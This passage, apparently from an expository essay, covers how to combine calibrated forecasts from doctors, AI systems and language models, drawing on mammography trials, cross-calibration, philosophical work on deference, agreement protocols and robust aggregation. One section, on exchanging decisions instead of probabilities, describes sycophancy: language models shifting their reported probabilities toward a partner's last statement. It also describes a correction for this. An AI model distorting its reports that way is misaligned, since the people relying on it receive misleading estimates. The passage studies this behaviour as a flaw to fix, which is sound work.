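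The adjustment affected recalls even more. The raw recall rate was higher with the AI (44.5 per 1,000 women, compared with 38.4 without it), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 compared with 38.3). Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but the claim that the AI found more cancers without more recalls still depends on having adjusted for the right things. The comparison also covers the whole AI system, including the tags on normal scans, so it can't isolate the effect of the safety net.

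Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, either. Of the 204 cancers found after an alert, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still only in the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, and treating those does harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports interval cancer rates from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so radiologists did not choose when to use it. Among about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). The trial's conclusion was only that screening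 with AI was not appreciably worse. The AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and also to advise them, so the trial doesn't test a safety net on its own.

The German study contains better evidence for overruling in the opposite direction, from suspicious to normal. The AI tagged 262,055 scans as normal across both groups, but radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women. Recalled women have further tests, so the outcomes of these disagreements are known. Only 45 of the recalled women had cancer, so the AI was right in 98.5% of the disagreements, far above one half. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed don't affect this comparison, because the two agreed on those scans.

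Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the AI group if no one had read the scans the AI tagged as normal. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than without the AI, instead of 2.5% lower, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. Letting the AI overrule the radiologists like this would increase accuracy. But across both groups it would spare 3,022 healthy women a recall and miss 45 cancers, so it is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about 67 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

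## When an expert's forecast remains right after hearing the others

In the 32-patient hospital, agent 2's forecast of 80% was calibrated, but it was far too high for the three patients to whom agent 1 gave 25%, none of whom was ill. A condition stronger than calibration rules this out.

Agent B is cross-calibrated with respect to agent A if B's forecasts stay calibrated when one sorts the cases by A's forecast as well. For every pair of forecasts a and b that occurs,

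Pr(Y = 1 | A reports a, B reports b) = b.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in a form that also covers questions with more than two answers. The condition applies to only one of the two agents. If A were also cross-calibrated with respect to B, the share of yes answers would have to equal both a and b, so the two agents could never disagree.

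Suppose that the family doctor in the city hospital now reads the radiologist's report before giving his forecast, and knows from experience what each combination of scan and history means there. He stops reporting 55% and 35% and reports these numbers instead:

| Radiologist | Patient's history | Family doctor's new forecast | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | worrying | 100% | 50 | 50 |
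| 70% | reassuring | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| 20% | worrying | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 20% | reassuring | 30% | 50 | 15 |

The family doctor is now cross-calibrated with respect to the radiologist, and following him gives the right answer for 160 of the 200 patients, compared with her 150. In the county, a family doctor who did the same would report 70%, 70%, 40% and 0%, and would be right about 150 patients, as many as the radiologist. No fixed rule could distinguish the two hospitals using the original forecasts. The new forecasts contain the missing information, so following the family doctor works in both places.

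A hospital can sometimes reject a claim of cross-calibration without knowing the diagnoses. If both agents are calibrated and B is cross-calibrated with respect to A, then over all the cases where A gives the same forecast, B's forecasts must average to that forecast. Agent 2's forecasts average 85% over the 15 patients to whom agent 1 gives 80%, so agent 2 fails this check. An agent can pass the check and still not be cross-calibrated.

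### A guarantee for every sensible rule

If B is cross-calibrated with respect to A, then the outcome is yes in a fraction b of the cases where A reports a and B reports b. The better answer in these cases is therefore yes if b is above one half and no if it is below, which is the answer B already gives. No rule that uses only the two reports can be more accurate than B, even if its designer knows the whole joint distribution. Following A is one such rule, so B is at least as accurate as A.

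Now take any rule that never contradicts both agents at once. Where the agents agree, the rule gives the same answer as both of them. Where they disagree, B is right in a share max(b, 1 − b) of the cases, which is at least half, and A is right in the rest. The rule sides with one or the other, so for that pair of forecasts it does at least as well as A. Adding up over all pairs gives

accuracy of A ≤ accuracy of the rule ≤ accuracy of B.

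With two agents, averaging, following the most confident agent, and the cautious rule never contradict both agents, so all three meet the worst-member standard here. The hospital doesn't need to know which of its two doctors is cross-calibrated. This partly answers a question Peng and colleagues left open about which restrictions on the cases would let rules other than fixed deference succeed.

The guarantee is only a minimum. With the new forecasts in the city, the doctors disagree about only 50 patients, to whom she gives 70% and he gives 40%. Averaging gives 55%, which leads to the same decision as her forecast. Following the most confident agent also leads to her decision, so both rules score 150 and lose everything he has added. The cautious rule follows his forecast and scores 160. None of the three rules can achieve complementarity, because his forecast already includes the benefit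 of combining the evidence.

The guarantee does not cover extremizing, because extremizing can contradict both agents. With a base rate of 60% and forecasts of 52% and 54%, doubling the average's distance from the base rate moves it from 53% to 46%, which makes the event less likely than not even though both agents forecast the opposite.

### Knowing everything the other agent knows

Cross-calibration holds whenever B knows everything that A knows and uses all of it. Suppose B reports, for each case, the share of yes answers among all the cases that B can't tell apart from it. A must report the same number throughout each of these groups, since otherwise B could use A's evidence to divide the group. Sorting the cases by A's forecast therefore never splits B's groups, and each group to which B gives b has a share b of yes answers.

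Having the evidence isn't enough if B doesn't use it. A locum who read every scan and history and still reported 45% for all 200 patients would be calibrated, but 45% would be wrong for the patients to whom the radiologist gives 70%, because 70% of them are ill. B doesn't need all of A's evidence, though. The family doctor read the radiologist's report but never looked at a scan. An agent who is always certain and calibrated doesn't need to hear anything, which is why certainty was a safe basis for overruling.

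*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of expertise by how finely a forecaster divides the cases. The coarsest division puts every case in one group and produces the base rate, while the finest produces the best possible probability for each case. One of the paper's settings involves a human who has all the model's information and more, such as a doctor who has cared for a patient for years.

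Many systems that pair a human with a model use another program to decide, case by case, which of the two should answer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this program has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases in which each is the better predictor. The calibration has to be finer when the human is more expert, and the program can't achieve it if the human relies on information the program doesn't have. If a hospital's doctor gave cross-calibrated forecasts, the hospital could do without the program and follow the doctor every time.

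The AI may also need to be cross-calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which people did not make better decisions when the AI advising them gave better-calibrated confidence scores. They credit Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez with an explanation, which is that if people have information the AI lacks, its scores should be calibrated with respect to their confidence too. For example, an AI might assign an 80% chance of disease both to patients the doctor strongly suspects have it and to patients the doctor has nearly ruled out. Those scores may be right on average but mislead the doctor about both groups.

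### Why a third agent breaks the proof

With two agents, a rule that departs from B's forecast can only favor A's. With a third agent, C, the rule might favor A over B in some cases and C over B in others, and so make both A's and C's mistakes. The following example uses a hospital with 120 patients and three calibrated doctors.

| A | B | C | Patients | Ill | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
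| 10% | 60% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 43.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 10 | 6 | 43.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 50 | 0 | 3.3% |

B's forecasts are right in every row, so they remain right whatever the other two report. B's yes-or-no answers are still wrong for 8 patients. A is wrong about 6 of the first ten patients and 4 of the second ten, and C is wrong about 4 and 6, so each makes 10 mistakes. Averaging the forecasts gives a no for every patient, which is wrong 12 times. Following the most confident doctor gives the same answers, because 10% is much further from 50% than 60% is. Both rules are therefore less accurate than every member, even though they never contradict all three doctors at once and B has nothing to learn from the others.

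Majority vote is safe among three agents of this kind. It differs from B only when A and C both do, so it can't be less accurate than either A or C. Among five agents, it can fail if a different three of the other four outvote B each time. Following B is safe in a group of any size, but it requires the hospital to know which agent is B.

### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of when to replace your own opinion with someone else's. Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. The person may have more evidence, or may be better at judging what the evidence supports. A family doctor who has read the radiologist's report is an expert for the radiologist in the first sense. A colleague with superb judgment who hasn't heard about the scan is an expert in the second sense, so the radiologist should describe the scan and then ask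 for the colleague's estimate, rather than simply adopt the one the colleague already has.

Under Reflection, the most familiar principle of deference, one should hold certain opinions on the supposition that the expert holds them. For someone with no evidence about a single yes-or-no question, ordinary calibration is enough to justify adopting the expert's forecast. Someone who has already arrived at a forecast a needs the expert to be cross-calibrated, which means that the expert's forecast is also right in the cases where that person's own forecast is a.

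Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection is too strict for modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. If you suppose that a particular set of opinions is the expert's, you become certain of something that a modest expert doubts, so you can't share all of that expert's opinions. A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that this set is the expert's.

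The repaired principle still allows deference to an inaccurate expert. In an example that Dorst and colleagues discuss, there are two possibilities, and the expert gives only 20% to whichever is true. Anyone who learns the expert's exact probabilities can work out which possibility is true, and so could the expert on learning them. Deferring to this expert therefore satisfies the repaired principle, even though the expert would lose every bet at even odds on the question.

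They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for every decision, to rely on the expert's opinions rather than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure. They add that when deference covers only certain questions, as it does with a weather forecaster, their standard and Reflection aren't equivalent even if the expert isn't modest.

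A small example shows how. A hospital knows that half of 400 patients are ill and nothing else about them, and a specialist gives these forecasts:

| Specialist's forecast | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 100 | 70 |
| 25% | 100 | 30 |
| 5% | 100 | 0 |

The specialist isn't calibrated, and is overconfident at 75% and 25%. The hospital should still prefer to let the specialist decide, whatever probability of illness makes treatment worthwhile. If that threshold is 72%, the hospital alone would treat nobody, while the specialist would treat 200 patients, of whom 170, or 85%, are ill. A hospital that knew the specialist's record could do slightly better by treating only the first 100, because 70% is just below the threshold. Handing over a decision therefore requires less than taking a forecast at face value. For a threshold of one half, A should be willing to let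 B decide whenever B is right in at least half of their disagreements, which was also the test for letting B overrule.

### Two experts and no compromise

Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, asks what happens when there are two experts. Al and Bert forecast rain, and you would like your own probabilities to meet three conditions:

- If you know only that Al says a, your probability of rain is a.
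- If you know only that Bert says b, your probability of rain is b.
- If you know both forecasts, your probability is αa + βb, where the weights α and β are positive, fixed in advance and add up to 1.

No one can meet all three conditions and also think that Al and Bert might disagree. To see why, suppose Al says a. Averaging the third condition over everything Bert might say gives αa + βE[b | a], and by the first condition this equals a. So E[b | a] = a, which means that Bert's expected forecast is whatever Al's forecast is. By the same argument, E[a | b] = b. The first equation implies that E[ab] = E[a²], and the second that E[ab] = E[b²]. Therefore

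E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] − 2E[ab] + E[b²] = 0,

and the two forecasts never differ.

In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Schwarz gives an informal reason. Suppose neither forecaster ever gives a probability below 1%, and Al says 1%. If Bert disagrees, his forecast must be higher, so splitting the difference always puts yours above 1%, which means you aren't deferring to Al when he says 1%.

Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic masters*, prove the same result for any rule, not only averaging, that keeps a forecast the experts share and otherwise gives a number strictly between theirs. They assume that the experts use only finitely many forecasts. One proof starts with the lowest forecast either expert ever gives. Whenever one expert gives it, the other must give it too, or the combined probability would be too high on average. Setting those cases aside and repeating the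 argument with the next lowest forecast shows that the experts always agree.

Wroński and Gyenis also describe a case in which both experts deserve full trust. Two kindergarten teachers try to remember which cookie a child ate. Dan recalls only the colour, and Eve only the shape. Their probabilities correspond to a batch of 100 cookies:

| Dan | Eve | Cookies | With jelly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
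| 40% (white) | 30% (square) | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| 40% (white) | 70% (round) | 23 | 14 | 61% |
| 60% (black) | 30% (square) | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| 60% (black) | 70% (round) | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Both teachers are calibrated. The true share is lower than either forecast when both are low and higher than either when both are high, so no rule that stays within the range of the forecasts can match it. Multiplying the two teachers' odds gives the right numbers here, but it fails in other cases. Suppose Al only ever says 70% or 80% and Bert only 60% or 90%. When Al says 80%, multiplying the odds always gives more than 80%, so if those results were right, Al could not be calibrated.

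Gallow considers deferring to neither expert individually, or letting one trump the other. If Al trumps Bert, your probability matches Al's forecast whatever Bert says. In Gallow's example, each forecaster says either one third or two thirds. If Al trumps and Bert's forecast is unrelated to Al's, then it rains half the time when Bert says one third, so you no longer defer to Bert.

An expert can be calibrated even when another expert trumps her, so Schwarz goes too far in concluding that trumping always rules this out. In the city hospital, the family doctor trumps the radiologist because his forecast is right whatever she says, but her forecasts of 70% and 20% are still calibrated. Gallow's proof applies only when both experts get positive weight, and cross-calibration puts all the weight on one. The trumped expert can then be calibrated as long as each of her forecasts is the average of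 the other expert's forecasts when she gives it. The radiologist's 70% is the average of the family doctor's 100% and 40%, and her 20% is the average of his 10% and 30%. In Gallow's example, Bert's forecasts are as extreme as Al's, so they could be averages of Al's only if the two always agreed.

Schwarz's own solution is to defer to different sources in different disagreements. Suppose today's objective chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and you are deciding what to think if your own probability tomorrow differs. Your later probability should prevail if it is 100% because you can see rain, but the 80% chance should prevail if your probability is still 60% because you never looked outside. You can defer to both the chance and your later self in this way, but no fixed weighting of the two would give the same results.

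Statisticians have a version of the same result. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of two calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated unless the forecasts always coincide. Write m = αa + βb. Because the agents are calibrated, E[Ya] = E[a²] and E[Yb] = E[b²], and expanding m² then gives

E[(Y − m)m] = αβE[(a − b)²].

If the average m were calibrated, the left side would be zero. It is positive if the agents ever disagree, so the average tends to be too low when it is high and too high when it is low. This is why extremizing can help. Gallow's theorem follows because the third condition would make the average calibrated.

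The average of two calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated in every hospital where the doctors ever differ. The theorem of Peng and colleagues concerns a more serious failure that occurs only in some hospitals, in which the average predicts the right class less often than either doctor does.

### Becoming cross-calibrated by exchanging forecasts

The family doctor became cross-calibrated by reading a report. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when two parties, such as a doctor and a computer model, reply to each other repeatedly. They consider a new case each day. The model gives a forecast, the doctor replies with one, the model revises, and so on until two successive forecasts differ by less than a chosen margin ε. Both parties then learn the outcome.

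Collina and colleagues' central condition is conversation calibration, which requires the speaker's forecast in every round to be cross-calibrated with respect to the forecast the other party has just given. The formal definition allows small errors and groups the other party's forecasts into ranges. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with correct initial beliefs meets the condition, but it requires much less than perfect reasoning, because the forecast has to be right only given the last message, not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues also show how to turn any predictive model into a program that approximately meets the condition with any partner by learning from past conversations and outcomes.

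Under this condition, every substantial revision improves the forecasts. Among cases where the previous forecast was a and the reply is b, a share b are yes. The average squared error of the reply is then b(1 − b), and that of the previous forecast is b(1 − b) + (a − b)². Averaging over all cases,

squared error before − squared error after = E[(a − b)²].

In the city hospital, the family doctor's new forecasts differ from the radiologist's by 30 points for half the patients and by 10 points for the rest. The mean squared difference is 0.05, which is also the gap between his squared error of 0.135 and hers of 0.185. The argument for two agents also shows that the share of right answers can't fall from one round to the next.

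The identity limits how long the parties can keep disagreeing. Each round in which they still differ by at least ε on a share δ of all days reduces the squared error by at least ε²δ. Squared error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. After that, the parties agree to within ε on all but a share δ of the days. The work builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that Bayesians with the same initial beliefs can't knowingly disagree. It matches a limit that Scott Aaronson proved for such reasoners in 2005.

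The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. The parties might need 1,000 rounds to agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of days. For a yes-or-no question with exact calibration, the squared error starts at no more than a quarter, which lowers the figure to about 250 rounds, still far too many to be practical for doctors. Collina and colleagues show that their program can be trained in a number of days that grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³), an expression that equals a billion when ε and δ are both 10%. These are worst-case limits, and real conversations may settle much sooner.

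Experts can agree without having pooled all their evidence. In the secret-sharing example, they agree from the start, although they may need to pool their pieces to learn the answer.

To extend the method to n parties, one central party has to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others separately, and each of them with it. Nobody's forecast has to be right given everyone else's at once. With ten other parties who each use ten different forecasts, this means checking 100 separate forecasts instead of ten billion combinations. The limit on the number of rounds becomes 2n/(ε²δ). This is enough for the parties to reach agreement, but as the example of the hospital with three doctors showed, it doesn't guarantee that an arbitrary rule for combining their forecasts is safe.

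### Exchanging decisions instead of probabilities

Doctors often tell each other what they would do but not how sure they are. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which this loses important information. Alice has two signals and Bob has one, and each signal is plus or minus with equal probability. Alice's first signal moves the probability of yes 20 points above or below one half. Bob's signal moves it 15 points further in that direction if it is plus, and 15 points back if it is minus. Alice's second signal moves it 10 points in the same direction as Bob's signal did if it is plus, and 10 points in the opposite direction if it is minus. Alice therefore can't use her second signal until she knows Bob's.

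When Alice's first signal is plus, an exchange of probabilities goes as follows:

| Bob's signal | Alice's second signal | Alice says | Bob replies | Alice concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus | plus | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| plus | minus | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| minus | minus | 70% | 55% | 65% |
| minus | plus | 70% | 55% | 45% |

When her first signal is minus, every number p becomes 1 − p. Each reply is cross-calibrated with respect to the one before, and Alice's final probability is the best anyone could give with all three signals.

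Now suppose they exchange only decisions. Alice says yes. Bob says yes whether he is at 85% or 55%, so Alice learns nothing about his signal and stays at 70%. They agree immediately and always say yes, which is the wrong decision in the last row, or a quarter of the time. This lowers their accuracy only slightly, because the last row is nearly a toss-up. They are right in 70% of cases when they exchange decisions and in 72.5% when they exchange probabilities.

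Probabilities help only if the listener can interpret them. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker who is over- or underconfident and who also shifts their report towards what the other party has just said, a tendency called sycophancy in language models. Suppose Bob halves the distance between 50% and the probability he should report, then adds the full distance between 50% and Alice's report. After she says 70%, he says 87.5% when he should say 85%, and 72.5% when he should say 55%. Alice expects either 85% or 55%, and both of his reports are closer to 85%, so she misreads his signal half the time.

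A record of past conversations can fix this. When Alice said 70% and Bob then said 72.5%, the answer turned out to be yes 55% of the time, so a simple correction can replace Bob's 72.5% with 55% before Alice hears it. Shi and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a correction based on the speaker's report and the previous forecast recovers the right probability for any distortion of this form.

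### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on a maze task that Davidson and colleagues devised in 2025. The maze is a six-by-six grid with one correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two agents each see a different half of the cells. They exchange messages for four rounds before each move, and a single wrong move ends the attempt.

The first experiments used small neural networks trained to solve mazes. The networks solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged only their preferred move. For one difficult move, where the correct direction was down, the first network gave 49% to right and 39% to down. The second gave 89% to down, and by the third round the probability was 99%. Performance collapsed when the researchers distorted the messages with miscalibration and sycophancy, but a correction using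 both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of it.

They then gave the task to four OpenAI language models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with 30 mazes and ten attempts at each. Stating probabilities instead of exchanging moves helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but the other three did about the same or worse. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, each model's average success rate was at least twice what it had been without the correction, and the messages were measurably closer to conversation calibration.

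A small improvement in the accuracy of each move can double the success rate. A path from corner to corner has at least ten moves, and all of them must be right. If each move had the same chance of being correct, independent of the others, raising that chance from 80% to 86% would double the success rate on a ten-move path, from about 11% to 22%.

Part of the improvement also comes from learning which moves are usually correct, rather than from interpreting a partner's uncertainty. Because of where the mazes start and end, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude alternative that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano this worked about as well as the trained correction, so most of that model's gain may come from learning the base rate. For GPT-5 the trained correction did slightly better after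 several rounds, which is modest evidence that it makes the finer differences between forecasts useful to a partner.

Another way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, at roughly ten times the cost. It didn't help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were highly overconfident except when all ten agreed.

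Longer messages didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses instead of four probabilities, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% working alone with the whole maze visible. The prompt included a warning that moves were timed and an instruction to hurry, which may have made it harder for the models to use long messages well.

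## What past reports and past outcomes make possible

The theorem of Peng and colleagues applies to a hospital that has to choose its rule before it has seen any forecasts. But most hospitals have records, and if the doctors are calibrated, each doctor's forecasts for past patients are enough to identify the most accurate doctor, even without the diagnoses.

A calibrated agent's accuracy equals its average confidence, so the hospital can tell from the list that the radiologist is right for 75% of patients and the family doctor for 60%. Following the radiologist is still fixed deference, but the hospital now knows that it gets the accuracy of its best member.

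A short list can be enough to show which doctor is more accurate. Under Hoeffding's inequality, when n independent observations all lie within a range of width 1, the chance that their average exceeds its long-run value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The inequality applies here because the difference between two doctors' confidence about the same patient lies between −½ and ½. If the radiologist's average confidence is 15 points higher than the family doctor's over 67 patients, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the radiologist is more accurate.

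All this assumes that the doctors are calibrated. A locum could pick four patients in nine at random, give them 95%, and give everyone else 5%. Judged by his forecasts alone, he would look like the best doctor in the hospital, because they average 45%, which matches the base rate, and his average confidence is 95%. But he would be right only about half the time.

### Why the best single source is hard to beat

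De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that the hospital could not guarantee more than 75% by using both doctors' forecasts. Their decision maker knows how each source of information relates to the truth but not how the sources relate to one another. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, relying on the best source alone gives the highest guaranteed payoff.

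In their main example, half of the patients have Covid and the other half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients have a cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. No study has recorded both symptoms in the same patients.

Treating everyone who coughs is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever is worth ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Neither figure depends on how the symptoms go together, because each rule looks at only one of them. A rule that looked at both might do better, but it can't guarantee more than 8.5, because the symptoms of 100 Covid patients and 100 flu patients might be distributed like this:

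| Symptoms | Covid | Flu | Value of treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 50 | 10 | 1,300 |
| Cough and fever | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Fever, no cough | 10 | 50 | −700 |

The table is consistent with both studies. Anyone who had it would treat the first two groups, that is, everyone who coughs, for a total of 1,700, or 8.5 per patient. If the best rule for these patients averages 8.5, a rule chosen without the table can't do better.

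The general proof shows that such a table always exists. The proof represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are the share of Covid patients and the share of flu patients that the rule treats. The rules that use only the cough, including those that also toss coins, fill a polygon, and so do the rules that use only the fever. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, for some correlation between the symptoms, no rule falls outside the smallest convex region containing both polygons, even if it uses both symptoms. The average payoff is linear in the two shares, so it is highest at a corner of that region. Every corner belongs to one of the two original polygons, so a rule that uses a single symptom can achieve this payoff.

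Accuracy is a special case, with a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a doctor is calibrated, the list of her past forecasts also provides the information about a source that the theorem requires. For example, the radiologist gives half of her patients a 70% chance of being ill, and 45% of all patients are ill, so 78% of the ill patients must get the 70% forecast from her. At the county hospital, which is a worst case for these two doctors, even someone who knew how many patients were ill for each pair of forecasts would be right about only 150 of the 200, the same number as the radiologist.

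De Oliveira and colleagues also prove that if one source is strictly better than the others, and every report can occur in both states, then only rules that follow the best source have the highest guarantee. A calibrated forecast of exactly 0 or 100% occurs in only one state, so the result again does not apply to sources that make such forecasts. Learning that the sources are correlated only because they draw on the same data would not help, because any correlation could arise that way. If the hospital knows how two of its tests are correlated, it can treat the pair as one source and compare it with the rest.

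### Different sources for different decisions

With more than two actions, it can pay to use several sources. De Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment to their example, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient. A patient may get either treatment, both or neither. The best source for this treatment is the fever:

| | First treatment | Second treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
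| Cough decides both | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Fever decides both | 6.5 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Cough decides the first, fever the second | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |

The rule guarantees a total of 17 however often the symptoms occur together, and no rule guarantees more. Oddly, it gives neither treatment to a patient with neither symptom, although giving both would be worth 10 whichever disease the patient has. Correcting this wouldn't raise the guarantee, because in the worst case every patient has at least one symptom.

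The same approach works for a single choice among graded options. Suppose the options are no treatment, the first treatment, and an aggressive version worth 50 to a Covid patient and −50 to a flu patient. De Oliveira and colleagues split the choice into two steps. Moving from no treatment to the first treatment changes the payoff by 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient, and the cough is the better guide to that step. Moving from the first treatment to the aggressive version changes the payoffs by a further 20 and −30, and the fever is the better guide to that step. Patients with a cough and no fever get the aggressive treatment, those with only a fever get nothing, and everyone else gets the first treatment. This guarantees 12 per patient, compared with 10 for either symptom alone.

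With two states and k actions, the decision maker never needs more than k − 1 sources. A source that is quite good at every step can be useless if, at each step, some more specialised source is better. With three or more states, a second source can raise the guarantee even when there are only two actions, so the best-source theorem doesn't extend to problems with three possible diagnoses.

### Counting which forecasts occur together

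A hospital that has kept both doctors' forecasts for the same patients can count how often each pair of forecasts occurs, in addition to how often each doctor gives each forecast. Guo, Li and Mu (2026) show in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* that the hospital can learn a great deal from the pair counts, again without knowing any outcomes.

Their example has two calibrated weather forecasters and three equal blocks of days. With 90 days, it looks like this:

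| Days | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Actual chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from the other two. Expert 2 gives 2/3 to the first 30 days, so it rains on 20 of them. Expert 1 gives 1/3 to the first 60 days, so it rains on 20 of those. All 20 fall in the first block, so there is no rain in the middle block. Expert 1 gives 2/3 to the 30 days in the last block, so it rains on 20 of them.

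Each expert is right on 60 of the 90 days. A rule that predicts rain in the first and last blocks and no rain in the middle one is right on 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 days, raising accuracy from 2/3 to 7/9. The experts' separate records could not have justified this rule, because two experts with those records might always have agreed, and then no rule based on their forecasts could have been right more than two thirds of the time.

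The conclusion doesn't depend on perfect calibration. If each forecast could be wrong by up to five percentage points, the chance of rain in the middle block could be as high as 15%, and the best prediction would still be no rain.

In the 32-patient hospital, where averaging was wrong about six patients, the same reasoning classifies every patient correctly. Agent 2 gives 25% to 4 patients and 80% to 15, so these two groups contain 1 + 12 = 13 ill patients. Agent 1 gives 100% to 13 patients, who are all ill and all in those two groups. The other six patients in the groups, to whom one agent gives 80% and the other 25%, must therefore be healthy. Each of the remaining 26 patients in the hospital has a forecast of 100% from at least one agent, so they are all ill. The same count works in the version with 3,200 patients and no certain forecasts, with 1,287 in place of 13. It raises the accuracy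 to 99.2%, from 86.75% for each agent and 80.4% for averaging.

### When the count doesn't settle the matter

For the radiologist and the family doctor, each pair of forecasts covers 50 patients in both the city and the county, so counting pairs can't distinguish the two hospitals. It does narrow the possibilities. Let t be the number of ill patients among the 50 to whom the radiologist gives 70% and the family doctor 55%. Calibration determines the rest:

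| Radiologist | Family doctor | Ill, out of 50 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | t | 35 to 50 |
| 70% | 35% | 70 − t | 20 to 35 |
| 20% | 55% | 55 − t | 5 to 20 |
| 20% | 35% | t − 35 | 0 to 15 |

None of the four numbers can be negative or exceed 50, so t lies between 35 and 50. The county (t = 35) and the city (t = 50) are the two extremes. In three of the rows the better answer is the same for every possible t. Only the second row is in doubt. If the hospital treats those patients with probability x, the number of right answers is

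60 + 90x + 2t(1 − x).

This is lowest when t = 35, where it equals 130 + 20x. The guarantee is therefore highest at x = 1, which means always treating them, as the radiologist would. With these two doctors, the hospital can guarantee no more by using the count of pairs than by following the radiologist.

Guo and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. Let P(e) be how often a combination e of forecasts occurs, ρ(e) the unknown share of those cases that are yes, and x(e) the probability with which the rule answers yes. Calibration requires that, for every agent i and every forecast a it uses,

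Σ P(e)(ρ(e) − a) = 0,

where the sum covers the combinations in which agent i reports a. The rule's accuracy is

Σ P(e)[x(e)ρ(e) + (1 − x(e))(1 − ρ(e))],

summed over all combinations. The best rule is the one whose lowest accuracy, over every ρ that satisfies the calibration equations, is as high as possible.

For a fixed rule, finding that lowest accuracy is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. Its dual is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value, so replacing the minimisation with its dual leaves a single maximisation, which standard software can solve. This becomes difficult as the number of forecast combinations grows, from four for two doctors with two possible forecasts each to ten billion for ten agents with ten each.

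The solution guarantees at least the accuracy of the best single expert, because following that expert is one of the rules the program considers and calibration fixes that expert's accuracy whatever ρ is. If the forecasts' calibration can be off by up to ε, the guarantee is at most 2ε below the best expert's actual accuracy.

Someone who knew the whole joint distribution might still do better. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, where a correct yes is worth three times as much as a correct no, the method guarantees 23/14 (about 1.64) per case. Someone who knew how the experts' information was related would get 5/3 (about 1.67). The difference may be much larger in other cases. In the city example, the best rule gives the right answer for 160 patients, while the method guarantees only 150.

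### Hedge

Outcomes allow a guarantee that doesn't require calibration. The Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, shifts its trust gradually towards the agents that have made fewer mistakes:

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. For each new case, follow one agent chosen at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply the weight of every agent that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number chosen in advance.

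With η = 0.0235, each mistake reduces an agent's weight by about 2.3%. If one of two doctors has made 50 more mistakes than the other, the algorithm follows the less accurate doctor 24% of the time.

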